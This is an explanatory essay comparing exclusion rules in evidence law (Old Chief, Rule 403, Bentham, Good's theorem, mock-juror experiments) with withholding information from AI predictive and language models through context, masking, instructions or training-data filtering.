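# When withholding information from an AI decision-maker improves or degrades its judgments

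## What do courts keep from a factfinder, and what can be kept from an AI?

Evidence law governs what a court may consider when it decides what happened in a case. In the United States, and in most countries that took their law from England, some of its rules keep true and relevant information from the jury. The usual example is an earlier conviction. If the accused is charged with assault and has been convicted of assault before, the conviction is relevant, because people who have attacked someone are more likely than others to do it again. But a juror may give it far too much weight, or may vote to convict because the accused seems to deserve prison anyway. People who hand decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice about what to show it, whether it scores loan applications or reads a case file and recommends an outcome.

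Johnny Lynn Old Chief had such a conviction, for assault causing serious bodily injury. After a fight in which someone fired at least one shot, federal prosecutors charged him under a statute that forbids anyone with a felony conviction to possess a firearm, so they had to prove the conviction, among other things. Old Chief offered to admit to it if its name and nature were kept from the jury, and the dispute over that offer reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Old Chief v. U.S.* (1997). The justices agreed that the full record was relevant, but the Court saw a danger that jurors would reason from the old crime to the new one instead of looking at the proof of the new one. It held that a trial judge abuses his discretion by admitting the record of a conviction like this when the defendant's own admission is available.

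### Judge and jury

In a jury trial, the jury is the factfinder, which means it decides what happened. The judge rules on the law and decides which evidence the jury may hear. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) sets out the federal procedure as it stood in December 2024. Under Rule 104, the judge decides whether evidence is admissible, and may consider almost anything except privileged material in doing so. Arguments over whether a confession is admissible must take place where the jury cannot hear them. Under Rule 103, the judge must also, as far as practicable, keep anyone from mentioning or hinting at inadmissible evidence in front of the jury.

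The trial reviewed by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Michelson v. United States* (1948) is a typical example. The prosecutor asked the defendant's character witnesses about an old arrest for receiving stolen goods. Out of the jury's hearing, the judge asked whether the arrest had happened, and the prosecutor produced a paper record of it. The judge allowed the question and warned the jurors three times that they could use it only for a limited purpose.

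Courts work hard to control what enters the jury room partly because they can learn little about what happens there. When someone challenges a verdict, Rule 606 bars jurors from testifying about the deliberations or any juror's reasons for their vote. Jurors may testify that prejudicial outside information reached the jury, but not about what effect it had.

### Relevance and the balancing test

The threshold for relevance is low. Under Rule 401, an item of evidence is relevant if it raises or lowers the probability of some fact at all and that fact matters to the outcome. For a fact F and an item of evidence E, the first condition amounts to P(F | E) ≠ P(F). The item's probative value is how much it should change the probability of F. The drafters' notes, printed beneath the rule in the U.S. Code's *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence* (2011), quote a standard treatise's line that "a brick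 is not a wall" and give the example of a defendant who bought a revolver shortly before a fatal shooting. The purchase is relevant even though it comes nowhere near proving that he fired the gun.

Relevant evidence is admissible under Rule 402 unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it. The most general of those other rules, Rule 403, lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweigh its probative value. The drafters defined unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", often an emotional one. They also told judges to consider, before excluding evidence, whether an instruction to the jury would be effective and whether a party could prove the same fact another way, such as by the defendant's own admission in Old Chief's case.

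Because the danger must "substantially" outweigh the probative value, courts still admit evidence when the danger is about as great as the probative value or only a little greater. For some earlier convictions, the presumption favors exclusion. When a defendant testifies, the prosecution may use his record to attack his truthfulness. But under Rule 609, courts admit a felony conviction that involved no dishonesty against him only if its probative value outweighs the prejudice. If more than ten years have passed since the conviction or his release, whichever is later, the probative value must substantially outweigh the prejudice.

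In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Jesse Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee, reported that many courts had misapplied even this stricter test and let in convictions that were inflammatory or resembled the crime on trial. Appeals courts seldom correct the mistake, because a defendant who doesn't testify in order to keep his record from the jury cannot appeal the ruling. In May 2026 the committee voted 7–2 to require a substantial margin for the more recent convictions too, and the proposal went to the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, for its September session.

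### What the rules exclude, and why

Rule 403 leaves the weighing to the judge in each case, but the drafters wrote fixed rules for recurring situations. Under Rule 404, a party may not use someone's character or other crimes to argue that he acted in keeping with them on the occasion in question. The crimes may still be admitted for another purpose, such as proving motive or identity. In *Michelson*, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that such evidence is relevant but worried that it would "weigh too much with the jury". Congress has not always shared that worry. Since 1995, judges in trials for sexual assault or child molestation may admit the defendant's other offences of the same sort, and jurors may consider them on any point to which they are relevant.

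Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. Courts exclude it, with many exceptions, mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. Privileges protect certain confidential conversations, such as those between a client and a lawyer. Under Rule 408, a party may not use an offer to settle a claim to prove that the claim is valid or how much it is worth. Courts also exclude, on constitutional grounds, evidence that the police obtained through an unlawful search or by getting statements from a suspect in violation of the right to a lawyer.

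These rules serve different purposes. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) follows the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška in dividing them into intrinsic and extrinsic exclusions. Intrinsic exclusions leave evidence out to make the verdict more accurate. Rule 403 is mostly of this sort, and so are the bars on character evidence and hearsay, at least in the usual account. Extrinsic exclusions serve some other aim, even if the verdict becomes less accurate. For example, heroin that the police found in an unlawful search is reliable evidence, but a court may exclude it to discourage such searches, accepting a greater risk of acquitting a guilty person.

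The distinction is not always clear. Without attorney-client privilege, clients would tell their lawyers less, so some of the evidence that the privilege seems to keep from the court would never have existed. Courts exclude settlement offers for both kinds of reason. An offer is weak evidence because it may show only that a party wants peace, and excluding it is also meant to encourage settlements. The rule's drafters found the second reason more consistently persuasive, so Wistrich and colleagues class the rule as extrinsic.

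Some researchers have proposed evidence law as a model for debates between AI systems, but only its intrinsic exclusions are a precedent for the idea that a decision-maker can judge better with less information. There may be excellent extrinsic reasons to keep something from an AI, such as a patient's privacy, but doing so will probably make its judgments less accurate.

### Bentham's objection

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, thought most exclusion of evidence was a mistake. In *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), he argued that people ordinarily get at the truth by hearing everything that bears on a question and giving each piece the weight it deserves. Whoever writes a rule of exclusion does part of that weighing in advance, for thousands of cases they have never heard. Bentham wanted courts to hear weak evidence and give it little weight. He feared wrong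 decisions based on incomplete evidence more than those based on imperfect evidence, since a retrial could correct the latter once the flaw came to light. He accepted exclusion where an item would cause more "delay, vexation, and expense" than it was worth, and he would have kept out hearsay where the court could reasonably question the original speaker instead.

The standard reply concedes that an ideal juror might weigh every item correctly, but real jurors are amateurs who serve for one trial, and courts have neither the time nor the money to train them. Withholding the items they predictably misjudge is cheaper and safer. This practical argument depends on facts about the particular factfinder. If a factfinder weighs earlier convictions correctly, or can learn to, there is no intrinsic reason to hide them. Anyone who wants to withhold information from an AI for the sake of accuracy therefore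 has to show that the AI would misjudge it and could not practically be trained to weigh it correctly. Evidence that jurors misjudge it is not enough.

Many legal systems without juries exclude far less evidence. In much of continental Europe, professional judges decide the facts, sometimes together with lay members, and they commonly work from a case file that includes the accused's record. They also give written reasons, so a higher court can check their reasoning, which it can't do when a jury gives only a verdict. Wistrich and colleagues point out that American judges sitting without a jury often apply the exclusion rules more loosely, on the theory that an experienced judge can safely sift evidence that jurors could not. That theory is open to doubt, because judges as well as jurors often fail to disregard evidence they have been told to ignore.

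### Where information can be withheld from an AI

What people can keep from an AI depends on how information gets into it. The simplest case is a predictive model, a formula that takes a fixed list of variables about a person and returns a number. A lender's model might take income, years in the current job and missed payments, and return the probability that the applicant will default. Its makers fit the formula to records of past borrowers, adjusting the weight on each variable until the predictions match what happened as closely as possible. To withhold something from this model, they delete a variable for every applicant, usually from both the past records and new applications.

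A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text rather than a fixed list of variables. It computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats to build up an answer. The text the model receives as input when it answers is its context, which includes the operator's instructions, the user's question, the earlier conversation and any documents that someone has supplied or the system has found by searching. Withholding information means keeping it out of all of these, so deleting a newspaper report from the file achieves little if the model can look it up.

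Training sets the values of a model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that its computation depends on. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, from web pages, books and computer code, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the words that actually come next get a higher probability. The model learns grammar and many facts this way. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as examples of good answers or human ratings of the model's own answers. It turns a system that continues text into one that follows instructions, or adapts it to one line of work. A developer can remove material before either stage, which is called data filtering.

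Withholding an item from an AI's context is easy to undo, and someone can run the same case with and without the item and compare the answers. But a model that never learned a subject in training lacks that knowledge in every later case, and a developer who regrets the omission has to train the model further. Even if a clerk deletes the defendant's name from the file of a famous murder, a language model may still recognise the crime from its pretraining, as a juror might who had followed the case in the newspapers. Filtering training data is therefore less like a ruling on evidence than like jury selection, where a court looks for people who do not already know too much.

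### Removing, masking and instructing to disregard

Suppose a case file contains the line "convicted of assault causing serious bodily injury", and someone wants the factfinder to decide without it. They can remove the line, so the file reads as if the conviction had never happened. They can mask part of it, writing "convicted of a felony" or blacking out the offence. Or they can leave it in and add an instruction to disregard it. Courts also use a narrower instruction, the limiting instruction of Rule 105, which lets jurors use an item for one purpose but not another. In a typical limiting instruction, the judge tells jurors to consider a conviction when deciding whether the defendant is testifying truthfully, but to ignore it when deciding whether he committed the crime.

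Old Chief's offer was a case of masking. The jury would have learned that he had a felony conviction, which the charge required, but not that it was for a violent assault. Masking keeps the part of an item needed for the decision but leaves a visible gap, and a factfinder may try to guess what is missing. A partial text can also mislead, so under Rule 106, when one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist on including any further part that in fairness belongs with it.

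Instructing the factfinder on how to use evidence loses the least information, and lawyers treat it as a milder measure than exclusion. The UNC School of Government's *Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time* (2021), a guide to North Carolina's version of Rule 403, advises judges to consider whether a limiting instruction would suffice before they exclude anything. But an instruction works only if the factfinder can and will follow it. Removal doesn't depend on the factfinder's compliance, although other items in the file may still reveal what was removed.

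An instruction to disregard something is just more text in a language model's context. The model computes its answer from both the instruction and the forbidden item, and the instruction does not guarantee that the item will have no effect. A simple predictive model cannot take instructions, so its developers can only delete a variable or make it less precise, for example by replacing an exact age with an age band. Developers can remove documents from a language model's training data or mask passages within them. They can also fine-tune the model not to use or repeat something it learned in pretraining. This is the closest training method to an instruction to disregard, and the knowledge may remain in the model's parameters.

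## Why would less evidence ever lead to a better decision?

A decision-maker who reasons perfectly should never expect to do worse by looking at one more piece of evidence, provided that looking takes no time, money or effort. The British statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. His result supports Bentham's view that courts should hear everything. Anyone who withholds evidence to make a decision more accurate is therefore relying on at least one of Good's assumptions being false.

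### Good's theorem

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes Ayer's example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding, and another given everything known about the race. Some philosophers held that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence. On that view both probabilities are correct, so it is hard to say why anyone should use the second to decide how to bet. Good answered that the better-informed bet has at least as high an expected payoff. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the proof in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

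The proof uses expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. *The requirement of total evidence* (Schurz, 2025) gives the example of a hiker who must decide today whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow, when the chance of rain is 20%. Carrying it is worth 3 points if it rains and −1 if it stays dry. Leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. The expected utility of carrying it is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the hiker should leave it at home.

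Now suppose the hiker can check a barometer first. The chance of rain is 95% if the barometer has fallen and 15% if it hasn't. The barometer must fall on 6.25% of days for these to average out at 20%.

Checking the barometer doesn't change the value of a fixed plan. A hiker who carries the umbrella whatever the reading can expect 2.8 points on days when the barometer has fallen and −0.4 on other days, which averages 0.0625 × 2.8 + 0.9375 × (−0.4) = −0.2, the same as without checking. But a hiker who checks can do better than any fixed plan by carrying the umbrella only when the barometer has fallen. That is worth 0.0625 × 2.8 + 0.9375 × 0 = 0.175, compared with 0 for always leaving the umbrella at home. The gain would be zero if no reading changed the decision, and it can't be negative, because the hiker can always ignore the reading.

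The general proof follows the same two steps. Let H_i be the possible states of the world, A_j the available actions, u_ij the utility of action A_j in state H_i, and E_k the possible results of looking. Someone who decides without looking can expect

max_j Σ_i P(H_i) u_ij.

Someone who looks first, and then takes the best action for whatever result appears, can expect

Σ_k P(E_k) max_j Σ_i P(H_i | E_k) u_ij.

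By Bayes' theorem, P(E_k) P(H_i | E_k) = P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i), so this second quantity equals

Σ_k max_j Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij.

In any state, the probabilities of the different results add up to 1, so the value of deciding without looking equals

max_j Σ_k Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij.

The last two lines differ only in the order of the sum over results and the choice of the best action. Picking the best action separately for each result can't give a lower total than picking one action for all of them. The two totals are equal only if one action is best for every result.

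Ayer had asked about evidence that people already have, while Good's proof is about gathering more. Good replied that consulting what one already knows also counts as a free observation, like looking something up in a record.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, and London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, spell out the conditions on which the proof depends. The main ones are:

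- Looking costs nothing, in effort as well as money.
- Looking does not change the facts, the available actions or what those actions lead to.
- The decision-maker will revise the probabilities correctly and then take the best action, and knows this in advance.
- The decision-maker has a single probability for each possibility, rather than a range.
- The choice of action is not itself a sign of which state the world is in, and nobody else behaves differently because the decision-maker has looked.

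Skyrms illustrates the second condition with a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it's dry. For the third, he imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a worm in his brain. The worm will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he should decline the experiment.

Ulysses had a similar reason to avoid the sirens' song, which he expected to convince him that the rocks were safe. Before sailing, he would have put the chance that the rocks were dangerous well above 10%, even assuming that he would later put it below 10%, because he did not trust the opinion he would hold after listening. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds for many unusual kinds of learning, as long as the decision-maker trusts that later opinion. Like Ulysses, a judge who excludes an earlier conviction does not trust the opinion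 that the jurors would form after hearing about it.

Even when all the conditions are met, the theorem holds only on average, and accurate evidence can still mislead in a particular case. Strong evidence of guilt will sometimes turn up against an innocent person, and a perfect reasoner who sees it will then convict someone they would otherwise have acquitted.

### Evidence that the factfinder overrates

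Most arguments for exclusion rest on a failure of the third condition, and an example shows when that failure matters. Suppose the other evidence puts the probability of guilt at 30%, and the factfinder convicts if it rises above 50%. A further item, perhaps an earlier conviction, appears in 60% of cases in which the defendant is guilty and 30% of cases in which the defendant is innocent, so its likelihood ratio is 2. A correct reasoner multiplies the odds of guilt by 2, from 30:70 to 60:70, which is a probability of about 46%. This reasoner acquits with or without the item, and is right 70% of the time.

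Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and an item of evidence appears against 18 of the guilty and 21 of the innocent. The item is twice as likely to appear against a guilty defendant as against an innocent one. A factfinder who treats that ratio as 5 puts guilt at about 68% whenever the item appears, and so convicts all 39 of these defendants, 21 of them wrongly. The factfinder acquits the other 61, 49 of them rightly, which makes 67 correct verdicts in total. If the judge had excluded the item, the factfinder would have acquitted everyone and reached 70 correct verdicts.

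Excluding stronger evidence, by contrast, can make decisions less accurate. If the item appears in 90% of guilty cases and 10% of innocent ones, a factfinder who convicts on it is right 90% of the time. Excluding it lowers accuracy to 70%, a loss of 20 percentage points. Exaggerating the item's strength does no harm here, because a factfinder who treats the ratio as 50 instead of its true value of 9 convicts the same people.

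In general, let g be the probability of guilt on the other evidence, and let a and b be the shares of guilty and innocent cases in which the item appears. If the factfinder would otherwise acquit but convicts on seeing the item, then admitting it adds g × a correct convictions and (1 − g) × b wrongful ones. Exclusion makes the verdicts more accurate when (1 − g) × b is larger than g × a, which is to say when

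(1 − g)/g > a/b.

The left side is the odds of innocence, and the right side is the true likelihood ratio. The factfinder convicts on the item only if the perceived ratio is higher than the odds of innocence, so exclusion helps when those odds lie between the true ratio and the perceived one. In the first example, the odds are 70/30, or about 2.3, which is between 2 and 5. In the second, the odds are the same but the true ratio is 9, so exclusion doesn't help. The same condition applies to evidence of innocence that a factfinder overrates in a case that would otherwise end in conviction.

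Whether excluding an item helps depends on the strength of the other evidence as well as on the item. If the item's true likelihood ratio is 2 but the factfinder perceives it as 5, exclusion helps when the other evidence puts the probability of guilt between about 17% and 33%. Below 17%, the factfinder acquits with or without the item. Between 33% and 50%, the item should tip the case toward conviction, so excluding it does harm even though the factfinder overrates it just as much. At 40%, the factfinder is right 66% of the time with the item and 60% without it.

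### Evidence that lowers the bar

A 50% threshold makes sense if a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal are equally bad. Someone who thinks convicting an innocent person is nine times worse should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. If the other evidence puts that probability at 30%, reaching the higher threshold takes an item with a likelihood ratio of more than 21. The item with a ratio of 9 is no longer enough, because it raises the probability only to 79%.

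The legal scholar Richard Lempert's *Modeling Relevance* (1977) applied both parts of this calculation to the relevance rules in evidence law, using Bayes' theorem and tables of how much a factfinder would regret each kind of mistake. A piece of evidence can distort a verdict by skewing the juror's estimate of the probability of guilt or by changing how much the juror would regret a mistake. A juror who learns that the defendant committed an earlier violent crime might weigh it perfectly as evidence and still feel less regret at the thought of jailing him by mistake. If the juror's threshold for conviction then falls from 90% to 50%, a 79% probability of guilt is enough to convict. With an AI, the operator can prevent this by having the model report only a probability and applying a fixed threshold separately, although the model may still get the probability wrong.

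Ehrenberg (2015), in *Less Evidence, Better Knowledge*, defends excluding hearsay. People assess second-hand reports every day by fairly relaxed standards of what counts as knowing something. Ehrenberg argues that admitting such reports leads courts toward those everyday standards, and that courts may then hold different defendants to different standards. Experiments showing that jurors weigh hearsay accurately would not refute this argument, because it concerns standards of knowledge. But it mainly supports treating defendants alike, which courts could do without reaching more accurate verdicts overall.

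### When examining evidence takes effort

Excluding evidence can improve decisions even when the factfinder weighs everything correctly, if examining evidence is hard work. Jurors in a fraud trial, for example, may ignore the financial accounts and judge by the defendant's wealth. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) presents a mathematical model of a juror who balances the value of a correct ruling against the effort of reaching it.

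In the main example, a juror must decide whether a car was travelling faster than 50 miles per hour. Before seeing any evidence, the juror considers every speed from 0 to 100 equally likely. The juror loses 100 points for a wrong ruling. One report takes 5 points of effort to understand and shows whether the speed was between 0 and 20. Another takes 35 points of effort and shows whether the speed was between 10 and 50.

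A juror who reads only the easy report will rule correctly if the speed was under 20. Otherwise the juror's best guess is that the car was speeding, which is wrong if its speed was between 20 and 50, so the overall chance of error is 30%. With the hard report, the juror errs only if the speed was under 10, which has a 10% chance.

| What the juror examines | Chance of a wrong ruling | Expected loss from errors | Effort | Total loss to the juror |
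|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither report | 50% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Easy report only | 30% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Hard report only | 10% | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Both reports | 0% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Society would like the juror to read both reports, since a just result matters much more than the juror's effort. But the juror loses least by reading only the easy report. If the judge excludes the easy report, the juror has to choose between reading the hard one, with a total loss of 45, and guessing, with a loss of 50. The juror reads the hard report, and the chance of a wrong ruling falls from 30% to 10%.

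In the same model, making a report more precise can lower the juror's accuracy. Suppose the easy report were cruder and showed only whether the speed was under 10. Relying on it alone would leave a 40% chance of error, so the juror would do best to read both reports and would always rule correctly. If the easy report is more precise, the juror finds it good enough to stop there, and accuracy falls. For the same reason, a judge may need to exclude more evidence from a jury that is better at understanding it.

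Exclusion works here because the easy report partly replaces the hard one. Lester and colleagues give the example of a toll record and a parking ticket that both place a defendant's car in New York. Seeing one makes the other less informative. Other items are more informative together. If the question is whether an American belongs to the yakuza, the Japanese mafia, then Japanese ancestry alone proves almost nothing, and neither does a missing little finger, which members cut off to atone for failures, but the two together are somewhat informative.

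Lester and colleagues prove that exclusion cannot help if every item makes the others more valuable and examining one never makes the next harder. Under those conditions, any items the juror would examine in a shortened file are at least as worth examining in the full file, so the juror would examine them anyway. They think trials seldom meet these conditions, because each side offers a story meant to replace the other's. They prefer broad judicial discretion to fixed rules because the value of excluding an item depends on everything else in the file.

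In the jury model, withholding evidence is the judge's only way to make jurors work harder. The operator of an AI can usually pay for more computation or require the system to address every document before it answers. The need to encourage effort is therefore a weaker reason for withholding evidence from an AI than from a jury, though it still applies if the operator has a fixed budget and the system stops at the first adequate answer.

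### When the probabilities are known only as ranges

Someone may know that a fact could matter without knowing which conclusion it supports. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) imagine a doctor who learns a patient's address while deciding whether the patient has flu or tuberculosis. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor doesn't know which.

Suppose a third of similar patients in a city have tuberculosis and the rest have flu. A doctor who ignores a patient's address and diagnoses flu will be wrong a third of the time, however tuberculosis is spread across the city. If the doctor instead takes into account that the patient lives in the north, the probability of tuberculosis could be anything from 0 to 1, because for all the doctor knows, every northern patient has it or none does. The same would be true of a patient from the south, so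 the doctor loses the precise probability whatever the address turns out to be. Statisticians call this dilation.

A doctor who wants to minimize the worst-case error rate would then do best to toss a coin, and would be wrong half the time. Grünwald and Halpern prove that no way of using the address has a lower worst-case error rate than ignoring it. Their proof assumes that the doctor knows nothing about how address and disease are related and has no view about which relations are more likely, and that a wrong diagnosis is equally bad wherever the patient lives. If the doctor knows something about the relation, the best policy depends on the details.

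The harm comes from making a new decision after seeing the address. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, instead compares complete plans that a decision-maker could adopt before the information arrives. One of those plans is to ignore the information, so having it cannot make the best plan worse. A doctor who could commit to ignoring the address would lose nothing by seeing it, so hiding it is useful only for a doctor who would not stick to that plan.

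Choosing a single probability does not always solve the problem. Many statisticians start by treating every possible relation as equally likely, because this is convenient and seems neutral. Suppose the doctor does this, and the overall rate of tuberculosis is 45%. If the first northern patient has the disease, the formula Grünwald and Halpern derive gives the next northern patient a 52% probability of having it, so the doctor switches the diagnosis from flu to tuberculosis. If neighbourhood has nothing to do with the disease, the doctor will be wrong about that patient 55% of the time instead of 45%. The error disappears after enough patients. Developers run the same risk when they give a predictive model a variable with only a few past cases at each value.

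### When other people react

Information can also do harm by changing what other people do. London and Mohseni credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing this in 1971. In a standard insurance example, a flood will destroy one of two farmers' harvests, and each is equally likely to be hit. They can insure each other by agreeing to share the surviving harvest. But if a public forecast reveals whose field will flood before they sign, the lucky farmer will refuse, and the other will bear the whole loss. If both farmers prefer half a harvest for certain to an even chance of a whole one, both would have preferred beforehand that there be no forecast.

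Skyrms describes a case in which some decision-makers would turn down evidence. An experimenter who is good at predicting people has placed a closed box beside an open one that holds $1,000. She has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the subject would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the subject would take both. She offers the subject a look inside the closed box before choosing, and warns that her predictions are just as good for people who look. Evidential decision theorists, who rate an action by how good it would be to learn that they had taken it, would refuse. They know that after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and that people who take both usually find the closed box empty. Causal decision theorists, who count only what an action causes, would look, and Good's theorem still holds for them.

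Attorney-client privilege and the rule on settlement offers guard against such reactions in court. Lester and colleagues describe a similar argument by the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico about character evidence. If a man's record makes his conviction likely whatever he does, he has less to lose by committing another crime, so courts should base verdicts on things he can still affect. Lester and colleagues note that this works only if potential offenders can predict what a court will exclude, which favours a fixed rule over a judge's discretion. Excluding evidence for this reason may prevent crimes without making any verdict more accurate. A party who knows what a factfinder will see can also choose what to submit.

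### Who can judge what to leave out?

Good's theorem supports the principle that people should use all the evidence they have. In a 1991 article, the philosopher Alvin Goldman denied that this principle requires those who control someone else's evidence to pass on everything relevant. For example, a judge may know that jurors misread a certain kind of evidence. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, quotes Goldman's view that rules excluding such evidence protect jurors "from their own 'folly'", much as parents keep dangerous toys from children. Goldman called this epistemic paternalism. He considered it justified if the people denied evidence end up with more true beliefs and fewer false ones, and he required good grounds for regarding whoever controls the evidence as an expert.

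Goldman acknowledged that defendants are the main beneficiaries when jurors are better at finding the truth. A seat belt law, by contrast, protects the people whose freedom it limits. The usual complaint about paternalism, that it overrides people's right to inquire as they see fit, has little force against hiding a variable from a lender's model. The main question there is whether the predictions improve.

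Goldman's defence could justify leaving every decision to the judge. Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, defended excluding whole classes of evidence in *In Defense of Rule-Based Evidence Law* (2008). Bentham had objected to weighing evidence in advance. Schauer replied that such rules work much like the rules in rule-consequentialism, a moral theory which says people should follow the rules that would have the best results overall, even when breaking one would do more good in a particular case.

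The item with a true ratio of 2 and a perceived ratio of 5 shows how a rule of always excluding an item can do better than a judge who decides case by case whether to exclude it. Suppose the other evidence puts the probability of guilt at 30% in nine cases out of ten, where exclusion raises accuracy by 3 points, and at 40% in the tenth, where exclusion lowers it by 6. Always excluding the item gives 69% accuracy. A judge who always chose correctly whether to exclude it would achieve 69.6%, but one who chose wrongly in more than about 18% of cases would do worse than the rule. The rule's advantage depends on the mix of cases. If the two kinds were equally common, always excluding the item would give 65% accuracy, and always admitting it would give 66.5%.

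In *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, Joshi (2025) doubts that people who withhold evidence usually know enough to do it well. In one example, Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green and wants to convince Peacock. Mustard doesn't tell Peacock that Scarlett was seen leaving the mansion that evening, because Peacock knows about Scarlett's bitter divorce from Green and would suspect her too readily. Peacock reaches the right conclusion about the murder. But she also knows that Scarlett has gambling debts and works in insurance, which Mustard does not know. If Peacock had been told about the sighting, she would have realized that Scarlett was Wadsworth's partner in an insurance fraud. Joshi calls such losses epistemic spillovers. To avoid this one, Mustard would have needed to know what else Peacock knew, as well as who killed Green.

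Withholding an item can also distort the judgment it was meant to improve. Suppose the police show a witness the defendant's photograph from an earlier arrest, and the witness then picks him out of a line-up. If the judge hides the arrest and everything that would reveal it, the jury won't learn about the photograph, and the identification will look stronger than it is. The jurors may then convict on a likelihood ratio of, say, 10 when the true ratio is 2. They have reasoned correctly from the evidence they were given, and they will make the same mistake in every case with a hidden photograph.

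This is a serious difficulty for Goldman's defence, because a judge can't know that excluding an item will help without knowing its true likelihood ratio, the ratio the jurors will give it, and the strength of everything else they know. The first two may also change with the other evidence. Judges do have some of this knowledge, since they see the file and each side's lawyers have good reason to point out a connection that helps their client. Joshi accepts that courts may be a special case, because a correct verdict matters far more than the jurors' other beliefs and the withholding ends with the trial.

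Schauer's rule-makers know less because they decide before any particular case exists. They can answer that a rule needs to work only on average and can have exceptions for common connections to the rest of the case, as Rule 404 does when it admits other crimes to prove motive or identity. That answer is good for a class of evidence whose meaning seldom depends on the rest of the file, but much weaker for a class that often explains other evidence.

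Someone who withholds information from an AI's context can test the effect, which a court cannot do with a jury. They can run hundreds of past cases with known outcomes, with and without the item, and measure how far the AI overrates it and in which cases its absence does harm. They could also try the milder remedy of telling the AI how much weight the item deserves, much as Joshi suggests that experts tell the public they have already taken a misleading finding into account. Filtering training data is closer to the situations that worry Joshi most. Like an official who tries to manage what the public believes, the developer withholds information indefinitely, from a system that will answer questions on many subjects, and can test only a small part of what the system may later need to know.

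## Can jurors and judges ignore what they have heard?

Courts would have much less need to exclude evidence if people could disregard it on request. American courts presume that jurors can, but Justice Robert Jackson of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in 1949 that all practising lawyers know this presumption to be "unmitigated fiction". Experiments on jurors and judges only partly support him. An instruction to disregard evidence often weakens its influence on the verdict, but seldom reliably removes that influence and occasionally strengthens it.

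### How psychologists test an instruction

In a typical experiment, volunteers called mock jurors read or listen to an invented trial and give a verdict. Researchers randomly assign them to versions of the trial that differ only in how they treat one disputed piece of evidence. One group never hears it, another hears it as admitted evidence, and a third hears it and then hears the judge rule it inadmissible and tell the jury to disregard it. The instruction worked completely if the third group convicts as often as the group that never heard the evidence, and had no effect if it convicts as often as the group that heard it admitted.

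Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers used this design in a 1997 experiment that Wistrich and colleagues describe. College students read about a man charged with murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. The evidence against him was weak, except for a wiretapped phone call in which he incriminated himself to a friend.

| What the students learned about the call | Share who convicted |
|---|---|
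| Nothing | 24% |
| The judge admitted it | 79% |
| The judge told them to disregard it because the police had no warrant | 55% |
| The judge told them to disregard it because the recording was inaudible | 24% |

The call raised the conviction rate by 55 percentage points. The instruction about the missing warrant reversed less than half of that increase, 24 points.

An experiment at the University of Chicago, published in 1959, found that telling jurors to disregard information could backfire. Thirty mock juries listened to a recording of a trial over a car crash. They awarded the injured passenger an average of $33,000 when they learned the defendant had no insurance, $37,000 when they learned the defendant was insured, and $46,000 when they learned the defendant was insured and the judge told them to disregard it. The researcher blamed the "fuss" over the objection for drawing attention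 to the insurance. But with thirty juries split three ways, a few generous ones could have produced the difference. The experiment also had no juries that heard nothing about insurance, and such juries might have guessed whether the defendant was insured anyway.

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with a total of 8,474 participants. They found that inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts towards the side it favoured, and that telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, a commentary for trial lawyers, quotes them as calling the remaining effect small but "quite robust". The effect remained whichever side the evidence favoured. When it favoured the prosecution,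 instructions were less successful if the judge gave no reason for excluding the evidence or said it had been obtained illegally.

### Does it help to give a reason?

Those averages match Kassin and Sommers's finding that students ignored an inaudible recording but not an illegal one. A recording that students believe is inaudible has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so they were right to give it no weight, whatever the judge said. A recording made without a warrant is just as informative as one made with a warrant, so to ignore it, students had to set aside something they had good reason to believe. The finding therefore doesn't show that students were obeying the judge in one case and defying him in the other.

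Extrinsic exclusions usually put jurors in this harder position. A judge enforcing attorney-client privilege or punishing an unlawful search can seldom honestly give jurors the explanation that works best, which is that the evidence is unreliable.

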